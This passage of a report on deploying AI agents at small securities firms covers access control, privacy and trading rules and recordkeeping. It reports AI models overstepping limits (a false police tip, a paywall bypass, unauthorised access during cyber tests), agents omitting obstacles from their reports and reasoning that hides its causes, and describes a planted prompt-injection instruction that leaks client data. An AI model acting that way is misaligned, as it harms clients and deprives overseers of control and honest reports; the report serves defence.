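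A formal notice on agents would be faster, and the 2015 notice on trading algorithms is an obvious model. The new notice could set out what evidence of testing FINRA would normally accept from a small firm. FINRA would almost certainly need the SEC's approval to go further and ban agents from payment systems, and the approval process would give firms a chance to object first.

FINRA could publish examination findings even more easily, because it already includes them in other chapters of its annual report. The findings would not bind anyone, but if FINRA reported that some firms' AI agents had quoted fees from outdated price lists, and explained what those firms had failed to check, a compliance officer could immediately run the same check.

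## Agent permissions: how they grow and how they can be limited

FINRA's 2027 oversight report suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. This is easiest when a firm first deploys an agent. Over the next year, employees will ask several times for the agent to have access to another data source, and the IT department will usually agree. Computer security professionals call this build-up of permissions beyond what a task needs "permission sprawl". FINRA does not use that phrase, but refers to "scope and authority" and "agent system access".

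### How an agent collects permissions

Suppose an advisory firm has 80 advisers and 12,000 clients, or 150 per adviser. One adviser starts using an agent to prepare for client meetings and lets it work under her own login because that is the quickest way to set it up. Her job includes reading her clients' files, changing their addresses and requesting payments, so her login permits all three. The agent can now do all three as well, although it only needs to read files and write notes.

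Her login times out every night, which interrupts the agent's early-morning work, so the IT department moves the agent to a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Approval for a new service account would take weeks, so the department reuses the one behind the program that emails clients their monthly statements. That account can read every client's file because the program needs to, so the agent can now read them too.

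An agent's permissions can grow through connectors, which are ready-made links to other systems. An adviser might connect her agent to her calendar in January, the firm's document store in February and a web browser in March. Each request looks harmless to whoever approves it, but nobody approves the combination. An agent that can both read client files and open outside websites has a way to get those files out of the firm.

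A firm might give an agent access to its billing system for a two-week review of fees. When the review ends, the access may stay, because nothing breaks if nobody removes it. Personnel staff usually have a checklist for departing employees that includes closing their accounts, but few firms are likely to have one for the end of a project.

The agent can also gain powers without anyone changing its permissions. Suppose the operations team has its own agent that corrects account records. The adviser's agent has no right to edit those records, but it can send the operations agent a request to edit them. Unless the operations agent checks who is behind each request, it will use its own rights to make an edit the adviser could not have made herself. Computer scientists have called a program in this position a "confused deputy" since the 1980s.

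### One adviser and 12,000 client files

The agent now helps an adviser who has 150 clients, but its account can read 12,000 client files. It does not need the other 11,850, which are 98.75% of the files it can read. This extra access does the firm no harm until someone attacks the agent or gives it a careless instruction.

Prompt injection is the attack to worry about most. An AI model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into anything. For example, he might send an adviser a PDF about a property investment that contains a line of white text on a white background. The hidden line tells any AI system that reads it to collect all clients' names, dates of birth and account numbers and email them to an outside address. The adviser sees an ordinary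 brochure and asks the agent to summarise it.

An honest mistake can affect just as many clients. Suppose the adviser decides to cut her fee and types, "Tell all clients that their fee is going down to 0.8%." She means her own clients, but on the shared account "all clients" could include everyone the firm serves.

The firm could instead give the agent an account that reads only her 150 files and saves emails as drafts:

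| | Shared account | Narrowed account |
|---|---|---|
| Client files the agent can read | 12,000 | 150 |
| Files her work does not need | 11,850 (98.75%) | None |
| Email | Sends to anyone | Saves drafts for her to send |
| Most the planted instruction could do by email | Send out 12,000 people's data | Put 150 people's data in a draft |
| Most the fee instruction could do | Send 12,000 emails, 11,850 of them to other advisers' clients | Write 150 drafts |

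The narrowed account still leaves some risk. If the agent can open web pages, it can leak data without sending email, by requesting a page on the attacker's server with an account number in the address. To prevent this, the firm would have to remove the browser as well, or limit it to a list of approved sites. On the morning of a meeting with one client, the agent needs only one file, but the narrowed account still gives it access to 149 others.

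### Controls, and what each one misses

A firm should start by giving every agent its own identity, meaning a login that no person or other program uses. If an agent shares a login with the program that produces monthly statements, for example, the firm cannot narrow the agent's access without also disrupting the statements, and its records will not distinguish the agent's actions from the program's. A separate login doesn't restrict the agent by itself, and it adds work. A firm with 80 advisers who each use three agents would have 240 logins, and each login needs a named employee who will notice when the agent no longer needs it.

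Once agents have separate logins, the firm can apply least privilege to each one. This works well if someone can describe the task in advance and the firm's software allows fine-grained permissions, but an older client database may allow access only to everything or to nothing. Least privilege also cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. For example, an agent that pays clients' bills needs permission to make payments, and an attacker who fools the agent can use that permission.

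Expiring credentials remove access that an agent no longer needs. If the billing permission in April had come with a two-week limit, it would have ended when the fee review did. Firms can set much tighter limits, such as a credential that gives access to one client's file for an hour. But a planted instruction can do damage within seconds, and an expiry date does little to limit access if the system automatically renews the credential whenever the agent requests it.

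A read-only default would have kept the agent from changing addresses or making payments until someone justified giving it more access. It is probably the easiest protection on the list to put in place. But stealing data requires only read access, as the PDF example shows, and reading and acting can be hard to tell apart on the web, where a search box and a complaint form may look much the same to an agent.

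A firm can require a person to approve payments and account changes before they take effect. The payment system itself has to enforce this requirement, because if the agent is only instructed to ask first, a planted instruction may override that. The person approving may still miss a bad payment.

Limits on spending and orders cap the loss when all other controls have failed. They need to cover totals as well as single transactions. An agent limited to $10,000 per transfer, with no daily limit, could send $9,500 thirty times in a night, for a total of $285,000.

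Finally, the firm should review each agent's permissions periodically. A quarterly review can leave a mistaken permission in place for almost three months, and a manager who receives a list of 240 logins with technical names may approve all of them. If the list shows which permissions each agent has used since the last review, she can question the unused ones first. She can't remove them all automatically, though, because an agent may need last year's tax forms only in February. She also has to check the permissions in use, because an agent may be using one every day that it should never have had.

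### Customer data and Regulation S-P

Existing law gives firms a strong reason to let an agent access 150 files rather than 12,000. Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule, requires broker-dealers and SEC-registered advisers to adopt written policies to protect customer information. The SEC amended it in 2024 to add duties that apply when that protection fails. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the amendments have applied since 3 December 2025 to advisers that manage more than $1.5 billion and to most broker-dealers with more than $500,000 in capital. Smaller firms had six more months to comply. Mondaq's *New SEC cybersecurity rules begin to take effect* reports that the SEC refused trade associations' request to postpone the dates.

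The current text of eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information* requires firms to have a programme to detect, respond to and recover from unauthorised access to customer information. After an incident, the firm must work out which systems and types of data were involved, contain the incident, and notify people whose sensitive information was, or probably was, accessed or used without authorisation. Sensitive information includes Social Security numbers, and account numbers combined with details, such as a date of birth, that could help a thief get into the account. The firm must send the notices as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after becoming aware of the incident. It can skip them only if a reasonable investigation finds that the information is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience.

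If the firm cannot identify whose information was involved, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information is in the affected system, except individuals it can reasonably rule out. This can mean many more notices when an agent has broad access. If the white-text attack succeeds and the firm learns of it from a client who has received a suspicious call, the narrowed account lets the firm rule out 11,850 people because the agent could not open their files. With the shared account, the firm needs a reliable log of which files the agent opened. Without one, it may have to notify all 12,000 clients of an attack that perhaps reached 20 of them.

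The rule also requires a firm's policies to be reasonably designed to ensure that a vendor reports a breach of its customer information systems within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm remains responsible for making sure that clients are notified. A small adviser can ask for this 72-hour deadline in its contract with an agent's supplier.

Regulation S-P is less clear about an agent that opens files inside the firm that its task doesn't require. In the earlier example, a representative's agent opened the file of her client's brother and mentioned his divorce in a briefing. The agent's login allowed this, so the firm could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access. The brother could reply that the firm had authorised the agent only to prepare for his sister's meeting. His argument seems better, but the rule's text doesn't settle it, and in many such cases the harm would be too small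 to require a notice. The rule also protects information, not money, so it does little for a client if an agent approves a transfer of the client's money to a thief.

### Orders and the Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, applies to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, or give customers access to one. It requires controls that act before an order reaches the market, whether a trader, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent produced it. According to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), these controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed appropriate preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker must also have controls against orders that look erroneous, such as one with an extra zero or one sent twice.

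The Knight Capital case shows why the limit has to be part of the system that sends the orders. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, the account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The order was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

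FINRA examines firms for compliance with the rule and describes its findings in *Market Access Rule*. The failings include thresholds set too high for the firm's business, no record of why a threshold was reasonable, and no proper procedure for changing one during the day. The good practices include "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and written steps for staff who release an order from a "soft" block, which holds it for review. FINRA also recommends a process for approving temporary increases in a limit and then restoring the original limit. An agent's temporary permissions also need to be approved and then removed through such a process.

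For agents, the firm should also make sure that the software placing orders cannot change the limits on those orders. Otherwise, an agent that hits a $100,000 limit while carrying out a $150,000 instruction might raise the limit, finish the job and report success.

The Market Access Rule could help against the attack described earlier, in which a planted message leads 2,000 agents to spend $500 each on a company whose shares normally trade $200,000 a day. FINRA criticises firms that fail to consider their controls in the aggregate, and lists a control based on average daily volume among good practices. A broker that checked each order separately would see nothing unusual about $500, but if it capped all agents' combined purchases of a stock at 10% of its usual daily volume, only $20,000 would get through, or 40 of the 2,000 orders.

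However, the rule mainly protects brokers and markets, and a customer can lose a lot of money without harm to either. The rebalancing agent that sold $50,000 of shares and left its client with a $6,000 tax bill placed a normal order in an account that could easily cover it. The rule also doesn't cover most advisers, because they send their orders through a broker, which knows the client's balance but usually not the client's instructions.

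### The Two Sigma case

The SEC's best case on excessive access concerns Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager that trades largely on the output of computer models. In January 2025, two of its advisory companies settled with the SEC over how they had protected those models. The case did not involve an AI agent.

According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma's live models read some of their parameters, the settings that affect what a model buys and sells, from a database. The firm reviewed and approved models before using them, but many of its modellers and engineers could edit the database and so change an approved model without going through the same process.

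Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeller made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some clients did better as a result and others did worse.

The SEC found that Two Sigma had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to reasonably address a known weakness, had no adequate written policies on it, and had failed to supervise the modeller. Separately from the models, it found that the firm had broken the SEC's whistleblower rule with agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

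Prosecutors later charged the modeller with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The indictment, as summarised by Foley & Lardner, alleges that he spent part of his pay on a multimillion-dollar Manhattan apartment and, after the firm uncovered the scheme, made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

An agent with permission to edit live settings would have the same access as the modeller. It might change a parameter because it misunderstood a request or because its instructions rewarded better-looking results, rather than for personal gain. The weakness would be the same, and the SEC could bring the same charges under the fiduciary duty and Rule 206(4)-7 without a new rule on AI.

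The case is uncomfortable for anyone who runs access reviews because of what the firm knew. Once a review has recorded that a meeting-notes agent can read 11,850 files it doesn't need, the firm can no longer say it was unaware. If the firm leaves the access in place and something goes wrong two years later, the review becomes evidence against the firm. This is a good reason to give each finding an owner and a deadline, but not to avoid reviews, since a firm that never checks access has a supervision problem of its own.

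The case is a limited precedent because it involved large losses, deliberate misconduct and a years-long delay. The SEC's current leaders have also said they want to concentrate on fraud and serious harm. A firm that finds an agent with too much access, corrects the access within a month and has harmed nobody is in a very different position.

### Agents that went beyond their task

Brokerages rarely publish what their software gets wrong, so most of the detailed evidence on agents comes from AI developers and outside testers. On 9 October 2026 the developer of Claude published a report on things its models had done on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

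- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shorteners, which give a web page a different address, to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch pages.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to say it might have information. The Philadelphia police found out only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

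Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A brokerage that lists forbidden actions risks a similar gap. It might forbid an agent to trade, withdraw money or change an address, but forget to forbid changing who inherits the account. A list of permitted actions is safer because any action the brokerage forgets to include stays blocked.

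In another case, Claude requested an access token and used it to query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts, data that is normally for sale. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that no person had authorised this and that Claude neither accessed nor changed any voter registration records. The data was harmless, but a firm whose systems issue a token to any program that requests one has effectively let its agents set their own permissions.

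Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Brokerages therefore cannot use the report to estimate how often to expect something similar. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works.

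More serious incidents have come from tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate doesn't apply to an agent that prepares meeting notes, because the testers had asked the model to hack and had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

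In four earlier incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Since even a leading AI developer did not know exactly what its own agents could reach, a brokerage with a dozen connectors should probably test what an agent can open instead of relying on the settings page.

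The rates in ordinary use appear to be much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of its completions (single responses). It gives the same upper limit for cases where one agent gave another too many permissions. At a firm whose agents produce 50,000 completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean five attempts daily. Most would presumably fail or do no harm, provided the systems behind the agent enforce the restriction.

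None of these incidents took place at a financial firm. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a closer test. Debenedetti and colleagues gave agents 97 tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank account from which the agent could pay bills. They planted instructions in text the agent would read, such as a bill, and ran 629 combinations of task and attack. Under their strongest attack, an undefended agent running on GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in more than half of the cases. The researchers then had the model choose the tools for its task before reading any outside text, and removed the rest. The attack's success rate fell to roughly 7%, and the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before.

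Newer models will have different success rates, but another finding depends on the tasks, not the model. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the legitimate task, such as paying a bill, were also enough to carry out the attack. This supports FINRA's suggestion about payment systems, because limiting an agent's tools protects least where the agent has a good reason to move money.

### What narrow access costs

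The main objection to these limits is that they take away an agent's ability to find a relevant document nobody thought to mention and then act on it, which is what makes it useful. If each of the firm's 80 advisers has to request access before five meetings a day, and each request takes four minutes, together they will spend almost 27 hours a day on requests. They would prepare for some of those meetings faster without the agent.

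This is a fair criticism of badly designed limits. A firm can avoid most of the delay by linking permissions to information it already has, so that the agent gets access to a client's file when the meeting appears in the adviser's calendar and loses it the next day. Least privilege can also allow broad access when a task requires it. If the adviser wants to know which of her clients hold a fund that has just suspended withdrawals, the agent needs all 150 files for a few minutes. A surveillance agent that compares trades across the firm may need permanent access to all 12,000, but it does not need to send email or browse the web.

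The objection is stronger for open-ended work, in which the agent cannot know what it needs until it has started. The *AgentDojo* filter has the same weakness, since it fails if one step determines which tools the next one requires. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a later system, CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone and then checks where each piece of data came from before the agent may use it in an action. CaMeL completed 77% of the *AgentDojo* tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Many firms would accept that reduction for payments, but they might not for meeting notes, where mistakes do little harm and the agent is used for convenience.

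Limits that are too tight can also backfire. An adviser whose official agent can't open anything useful may paste client data into a chatbot on her phone, where the firm has no control. And if agents tend to work around restrictions, as Anthropic reports, more restrictions will lead to more attempts. A firm should test that its agent stops and tells the adviser when a system refuses a request, rather than looking for another login.

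At the 80-adviser firm, some limits add much more work than others. Removing the agent's access to the 11,850 irrelevant files adds almost no work for the adviser, who never wanted them. Having the agent save emails as drafts adds one click per email. Keeping it out of the payment system adds the most work, because someone has to enter each transfer by hand. A small firm may have fewer choices if its vendor offers only full access or none. It can then buy a different product, or use the agent without connecting it to client files, which makes the agent less useful.

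## Records: what must be kept and what a log can prove

Firms need records of what an agent did, because narrow permissions only limit what it can do. An SEC examiner may ask the 80-adviser firm about an agent's actions three years later, when the adviser who ran it has left and the vendor has replaced the model. The firm can then rely only on what it stored at the time. Securities law already requires firms to keep many records, although the people who wrote the rules had order tickets and letters in mind.

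### What the rules require

Lawyers use "books and records" for the documents that securities law obliges a firm to make, keep and produce to examiners. FINRA describes regulators' access to them as one purpose of the rules. Four rules matter most for agents:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act Rule 17a-3 | Broker-dealers | Records a firm must create, such as a daily list of trades and cash movements, a memorandum of each order and a record of each customer's account | Rule 17a-4 sets the period |
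| Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Storage of those records, and of others such as business communications | Six years for the daily list; three for order memoranda and communications |
| FINRA Rule 4511 | FINRA's member firms | Records that FINRA's own rules require | Six years, unless another rule sets a period |
| Advisers Act Rule 204-2 | Advisers that have registered with the SEC or ought to have | Order memoranda, compliance policies, and written communications about advice, orders and client money | Generally five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |

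eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires a broker-dealer's order memorandum to show the terms, the account, the price, and the times at which the firm received the order and sent it on. The memorandum must also name the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the customer entered the order herself on an electronic system, the firm only has to note that. The note could look the same whether she placed the order herself or an agent she had connected to her account did, so these memoranda may not help a regulator count the trades that customers' agents make.

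The order memorandum is harder for an adviser to complete when the firm's own AI agent trades. eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* requires it to identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. If a rebalancing agent did both, leaving the two lines blank makes the memorandum incomplete. Entering the name of a portfolio manager who never saw the trade makes it false, and the same rule requires records to be "true, accurate and current". The honest solution is to name both the agent and the employee responsible for it, and to state what each did. The rule's text neither mentions nor prohibits this.

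eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives a broker-dealer two options for storing records electronically. It can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which it could recreate the original, or it can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* applies the same requirement to records under FINRA's rules. If an agent changes a client's address, a firm that relies on an audit trail has to preserve the old address, the new one and the time of the change. An agent's built-in log may satisfy neither option, for instance because an administrator can edit it or the software deletes entries after 30 days.

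Advisers have more freedom than broker-dealers because they need neither an audit trail nor unerasable storage. They must still index their electronic records, store a duplicate separately, limit access to authorised people and reasonably protect the records from loss or alteration. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) quotes a speaker who told an American Bar Association audience that the rule's language "still reflects a paper-based mindset". The rule still requires advisers to give examiners a legible printout on request.

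### Prompts, outputs, steps and meeting summaries

The SEC and FINRA had no retention rule specifically for AI as of August 2026, according to lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The general rules therefore apply, and whether a firm must keep a document under them depends on the type of document. For broker-dealers, the widest category is communications relating to the firm's "business as such", including internal memoranda. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that the rule has used this phrase since 1961 without defining it.

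A broker must keep a customer's message to its AI agent as it would keep an email, because the customer has written to her broker. An employee's prompt is harder to classify. If a representative types "sell 200 of Mrs Hall's utility shares", Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum, because the rule covers instructions between employees, even if no trade follows. Hardly anyone would want the firm to store a prompt like "shorten this paragraph" for three years. Many prompts fall between these two, such as "which of my clients could afford to lose money on this fund?"

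Firms arguably have to keep such a prompt because it serves the same purpose as a memo to an assistant, and Rule 17a-4 covers internal memos. The counterargument is that a communication needs two people, and typing into a model is closer to typing into a spreadsheet. According to Gibson Dunn, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, has asked the SEC to expressly exclude the inputs and outputs of AI tools, which suggests that its members are not confident the current text already excludes them.

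A very literal reading would also make the recordkeeping duty depend on where the server is, which would be strange. A prompt to a vendor's model leaves the firm and a reply comes back, much like an exchange of letters, while the same prompt to a model on the firm's own computers never leaves the firm. A better test is what the employee used the prompt for, and the question about which clients could afford a loss looks like part of recommending a fund.

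A draft becomes a communication once the firm sends it to a customer, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Rule 17a-4 also covers "any approvals" of communications the firm sends, so if a principal approves an agent's email, the firm must keep both the email and the approval. It is less clear whether firms must keep unsent drafts, especially for advisers, because Rule 204-2 extends to written communications about advice "proposed to be given". An agent's note suggesting that a client move into bonds might qualify even if the adviser rejects it. But the rule covers communications that the adviser sends or receives, and a note from the firm's own software is arguably neither. The firm has a reason to keep rejected drafts anyway, since they show that someone was reviewing the agent's work critically.

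Whether a broker-dealer must record an agent's intermediate step depends on what the step does. A step that enters an order needs an order memorandum, and one that sends cash belongs in the daily list. No rule plainly requires a broker-dealer to record that its agent read a file or compared two phone numbers. Snell & Wilmer advises that firms must preserve the detailed record of an agent's steps. That advice therefore has good support for steps that change something, but much less for the rest. If one agent sends another an instruction to edit a client's record, the message looks a lot like a memo between departments, although no person wrote or read it.

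Rule 204-2 requires an adviser that votes its clients' shares to keep any document it created that was material to deciding how to vote or that records the basis for the decision. If an agent analyses a vote on a director's pay and the adviser follows its recommendation, the adviser probably has to keep the analysis.

Firms also dispute the wider reading of the rules when it is applied to AI meeting summaries. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) describes AI-generated meeting transcripts as "not communications at all". A conversation is oral, and a transcript that stays in a folder is not correspondence. An adviser's handwritten notes of the same meeting would raise much the same question.

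This argument weakens once someone uses the summary. If the adviser emails it to the client, it is a written communication about advice. If it records that the client asked to buy a particular fund, it contains an instruction that Rule 204-2 requires the firm to write down anyway. An inaccurate summary can also be worse than none. A client might say, "Don't sell the utility shares before January," and the summary might read, "Client agreed to sell utility shares in January." If the firm has deleted the recording, its only evidence supports a sale the client never approved. The adviser could prevent this with little effort by checking the summary the same day, while the adviser still remembers the meeting.

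The SEC may settle part of this by clarifying or removing the "business as such" test. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that a proposal to do so was one of two record-keeping proposals on the agency's agenda for October. Neither appears to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, a firm that is unsure about a document should usually keep it, because it cannot recreate the record later.

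### One log entry, field by field

A prompt and output log stores what people ask a model and what it returns. An action log, made by the systems an agent uses, records each tool call, data access and change. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as a payment system. Almazora reports that FINRA now suggests detailed activity logs for agents.

The client who moved house and asked for $15,000 provides a good test. At a firm whose payment system holds every transfer until a principal approves it, the full entry for her payment might look like this:

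| Field | Entry | What the firm might be unable to show without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:03:07 | Whether the payment request came before or after the address change |
| Agent identity | Client-requests agent 2, under its own login | Which program asked for the transfer |
| User | Operations clerk, employee 118 | Who set the task, and whether she had the authority to |
| Prompt | "Deal with this client's email", the email itself and the agent's standing instructions | Whether the fault lay in the request or in the agent's work |
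| Data retrieved | Client record as it stood at 10:01: cash of $21,400, the phone number on file, no earlier payment to the new bank account | Whether the agent missed a warning or never saw one |
| Tool call | Create transfer of $15,000 to bank account ending 4471 | What the agent asked the payment system to do |
| Result | Held for approval; released at 10:41 | Whether the money left |
| Model version | The vendor's exact release, with version 14 of the firm's instructions | Which other clients the same fault may have affected |
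| Settings | Randomness 0.2; transfers allowed up to $25,000 | Whether the firm had permitted a transfer of this size |
| Approver | Principal, employee 31, at 10:41, with the note "phoned client on old number" | Who checked the payment, and how |

An examiner could establish from this entry that the clerk passed on the email, that the agent retrieved a record showing no earlier payment to the bank account, and that no money moved until a principal approved the transfer 38 minutes later. The note about the old phone number is useful because any new number in the email would be the thief's if a thief wrote it.

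The entry cannot prove that the email was genuine or that the principal made the call. The examiner would need the phone system's records to confirm the call. The entry shows what information the model had when it accepted the email, but not why it accepted it.

The data field has to hold a copy of what the agent read, or a link to a version that cannot change. If it links to the client's live record, an examiner who opens it in 2029 will see the client's address and phone number as of 2029, which may differ from what the agent read. The firm's clocks also have to agree. If the customer database's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of the payment system's, a notice sent just before a transfer can appear to have been sent after it.

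Even a detailed log proves little about events it leaves out. FINRA has observed firms capturing log data from a broad set of sources, and a second source lets a firm check for gaps. If the payment system shows 212 transfers under the agent's login and the agent's log shows 209, the firm needs to find out why three are missing. Without this comparison, the firm may rely on a log that lacks the entries it needs.

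### Which model did the work

A model version is the exact release of a model, with its settings and instructions, that produced an output. Vendors can update a model without changing its product name, so a log that contains only that name may cover several versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Software developers could request either version by its dated name, and a brokerage should request models by dated name where its vendor allows it.

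An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt because its word selection is normally partly random. Setting the randomness to zero does not always prevent this. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting on an open model and got 80 different answers. It traced the differences to calculations that varied slightly with how many requests the server was handling at once.

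A firm therefore can't prove what its agent did in March by running the prompt again in December. But running it many times can show how likely the error was. If the old model accepts a suspicious email in 97 of 100 trials, the firm has a fault that probably affected other clients, whereas if it does so in only three, the firm may have been unlucky. These trials require the old model, which the vendor may have retired. A firm that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy and rerun it years later, though it must pay for suitable computers and people to maintain them.

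Rule 17a-4 already deals with a similar problem in older software. According to the eCFR, a broker-dealer must keep its reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months or be able to reproduce them promptly. If it has changed its computer system and can no longer reproduce a report in any format, it must be able to produce a record of the parameters that generated the report. This provision doesn't cover agents in general, but it follows a sensible principle, that a firm that cannot rerun a system should at least know how it had set the system up.

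For an agent, that means recording the exact model release, the standing instructions, the settings, the available tools, and the date of every change to these. The instructions deserve as much attention as the model, because a line added by an employee, such as "avoid troubling clients with follow-up questions", could change how the agent handles a suspicious email more than a new release would.

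An agent's old instructions may also be records that the firm must keep. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep each compliance and procedures manual, with its revisions, until three years after the firm stops using the manual. If the only description of how the firm checks an address change is in the agent's instructions, an examiner could reasonably treat them as part of the manual.

The vendor controls much of this information, so the firm has to secure it by contract. A good contract would require the vendor to:

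- identify the exact model release in every log entry;
- give notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, and keep the old one available while the firm tests the new one;
- let the firm export complete logs in a format it can read without the vendor's software;
- keep the logs for as long as the law requires, or hand them over before deleting them;
- obtain the same terms from any other company whose model it uses.

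FINRA also suggests procedures for vendors to return or destroy a firm's data when a contract ends. The firm should insist on getting its agent logs back before the vendor destroys them, because losing the only copy after a year could put the firm in breach of a six-year retention rule. A six-person brokerage probably can't negotiate these terms with a large AI developer, but it can check which ones the standard contract includes and export its logs every month.

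### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

An agent usually reports what it did when it finishes a task, and many models also write out their reasoning as they work. This text is useful, but it comes from the same model whose work the firm is trying to check. If the payment system rejects the $15,000 transfer because the account number is wrong, the agent may still tell the client that both jobs are complete, and only the payment system's log would show the rejection.

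OpenAI reported a related problem in November 2026, when it introduced the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. A brokerage could try similar instructions, but it would still need the payment system's log to check whether they worked.

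A model's stated reasoning can also differ from what led to its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer a hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the researchers could detect the omissions only because they knew what had changed the answer, which a brokerage reading its agent's reasoning normally doesn't know.

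In the address example, the agent might write that it trusted the email because the style matched the client's earlier messages, even though it would have accepted any email containing her account number. The firm could test this by sending the agent copies of the email in a test system, changing one detail at a time. If the agent accepts a version in a very different style, its explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

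The written reasoning is still worth keeping for important decisions because an investigator can check it against the action log. If the reasoning refers to the phone number on file, for example, the log will show whether the agent retrieved that number. Some vendors provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence.

An action log shows what an agent did but not what it was trying to achieve, and if the agent uses a web browser, the log may be little more than a list of clicks. An agent that could edit the log could destroy evidence, either by mistake or because an attacker instructed it to. The systems around the agent should therefore write the log, and the agent's login should have no permission to change it.

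### What logging costs

Storage is the smallest cost. A firm with 50 agents, each doing 200 tasks a day with 30 steps per task, would log 300,000 steps a day. At 10 kilobytes a step, that is 3 gigabytes a day, or about 6.6 terabytes over six full years. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly the price of basic cloud storage, storing all six years of logs would cost about $130 a month. Storage that meets Rule 17a-4 costs more, but even ten times that amount would be small for a firm running 50 agents.

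The total rises quickly if each step saves a new copy of every document the agent opens. A 2-megabyte PDF at every step would add 600 gigabytes a day, so the firm should store each document once and refer to it from the log.

Reading the logs is far more expensive. The 50 agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and if an employee took two minutes to check each one, the firm would need about 42 people working eight hours a day. If an adviser had to supply one day's log as a printout, it would fill a million pages at 3,000 characters a page.

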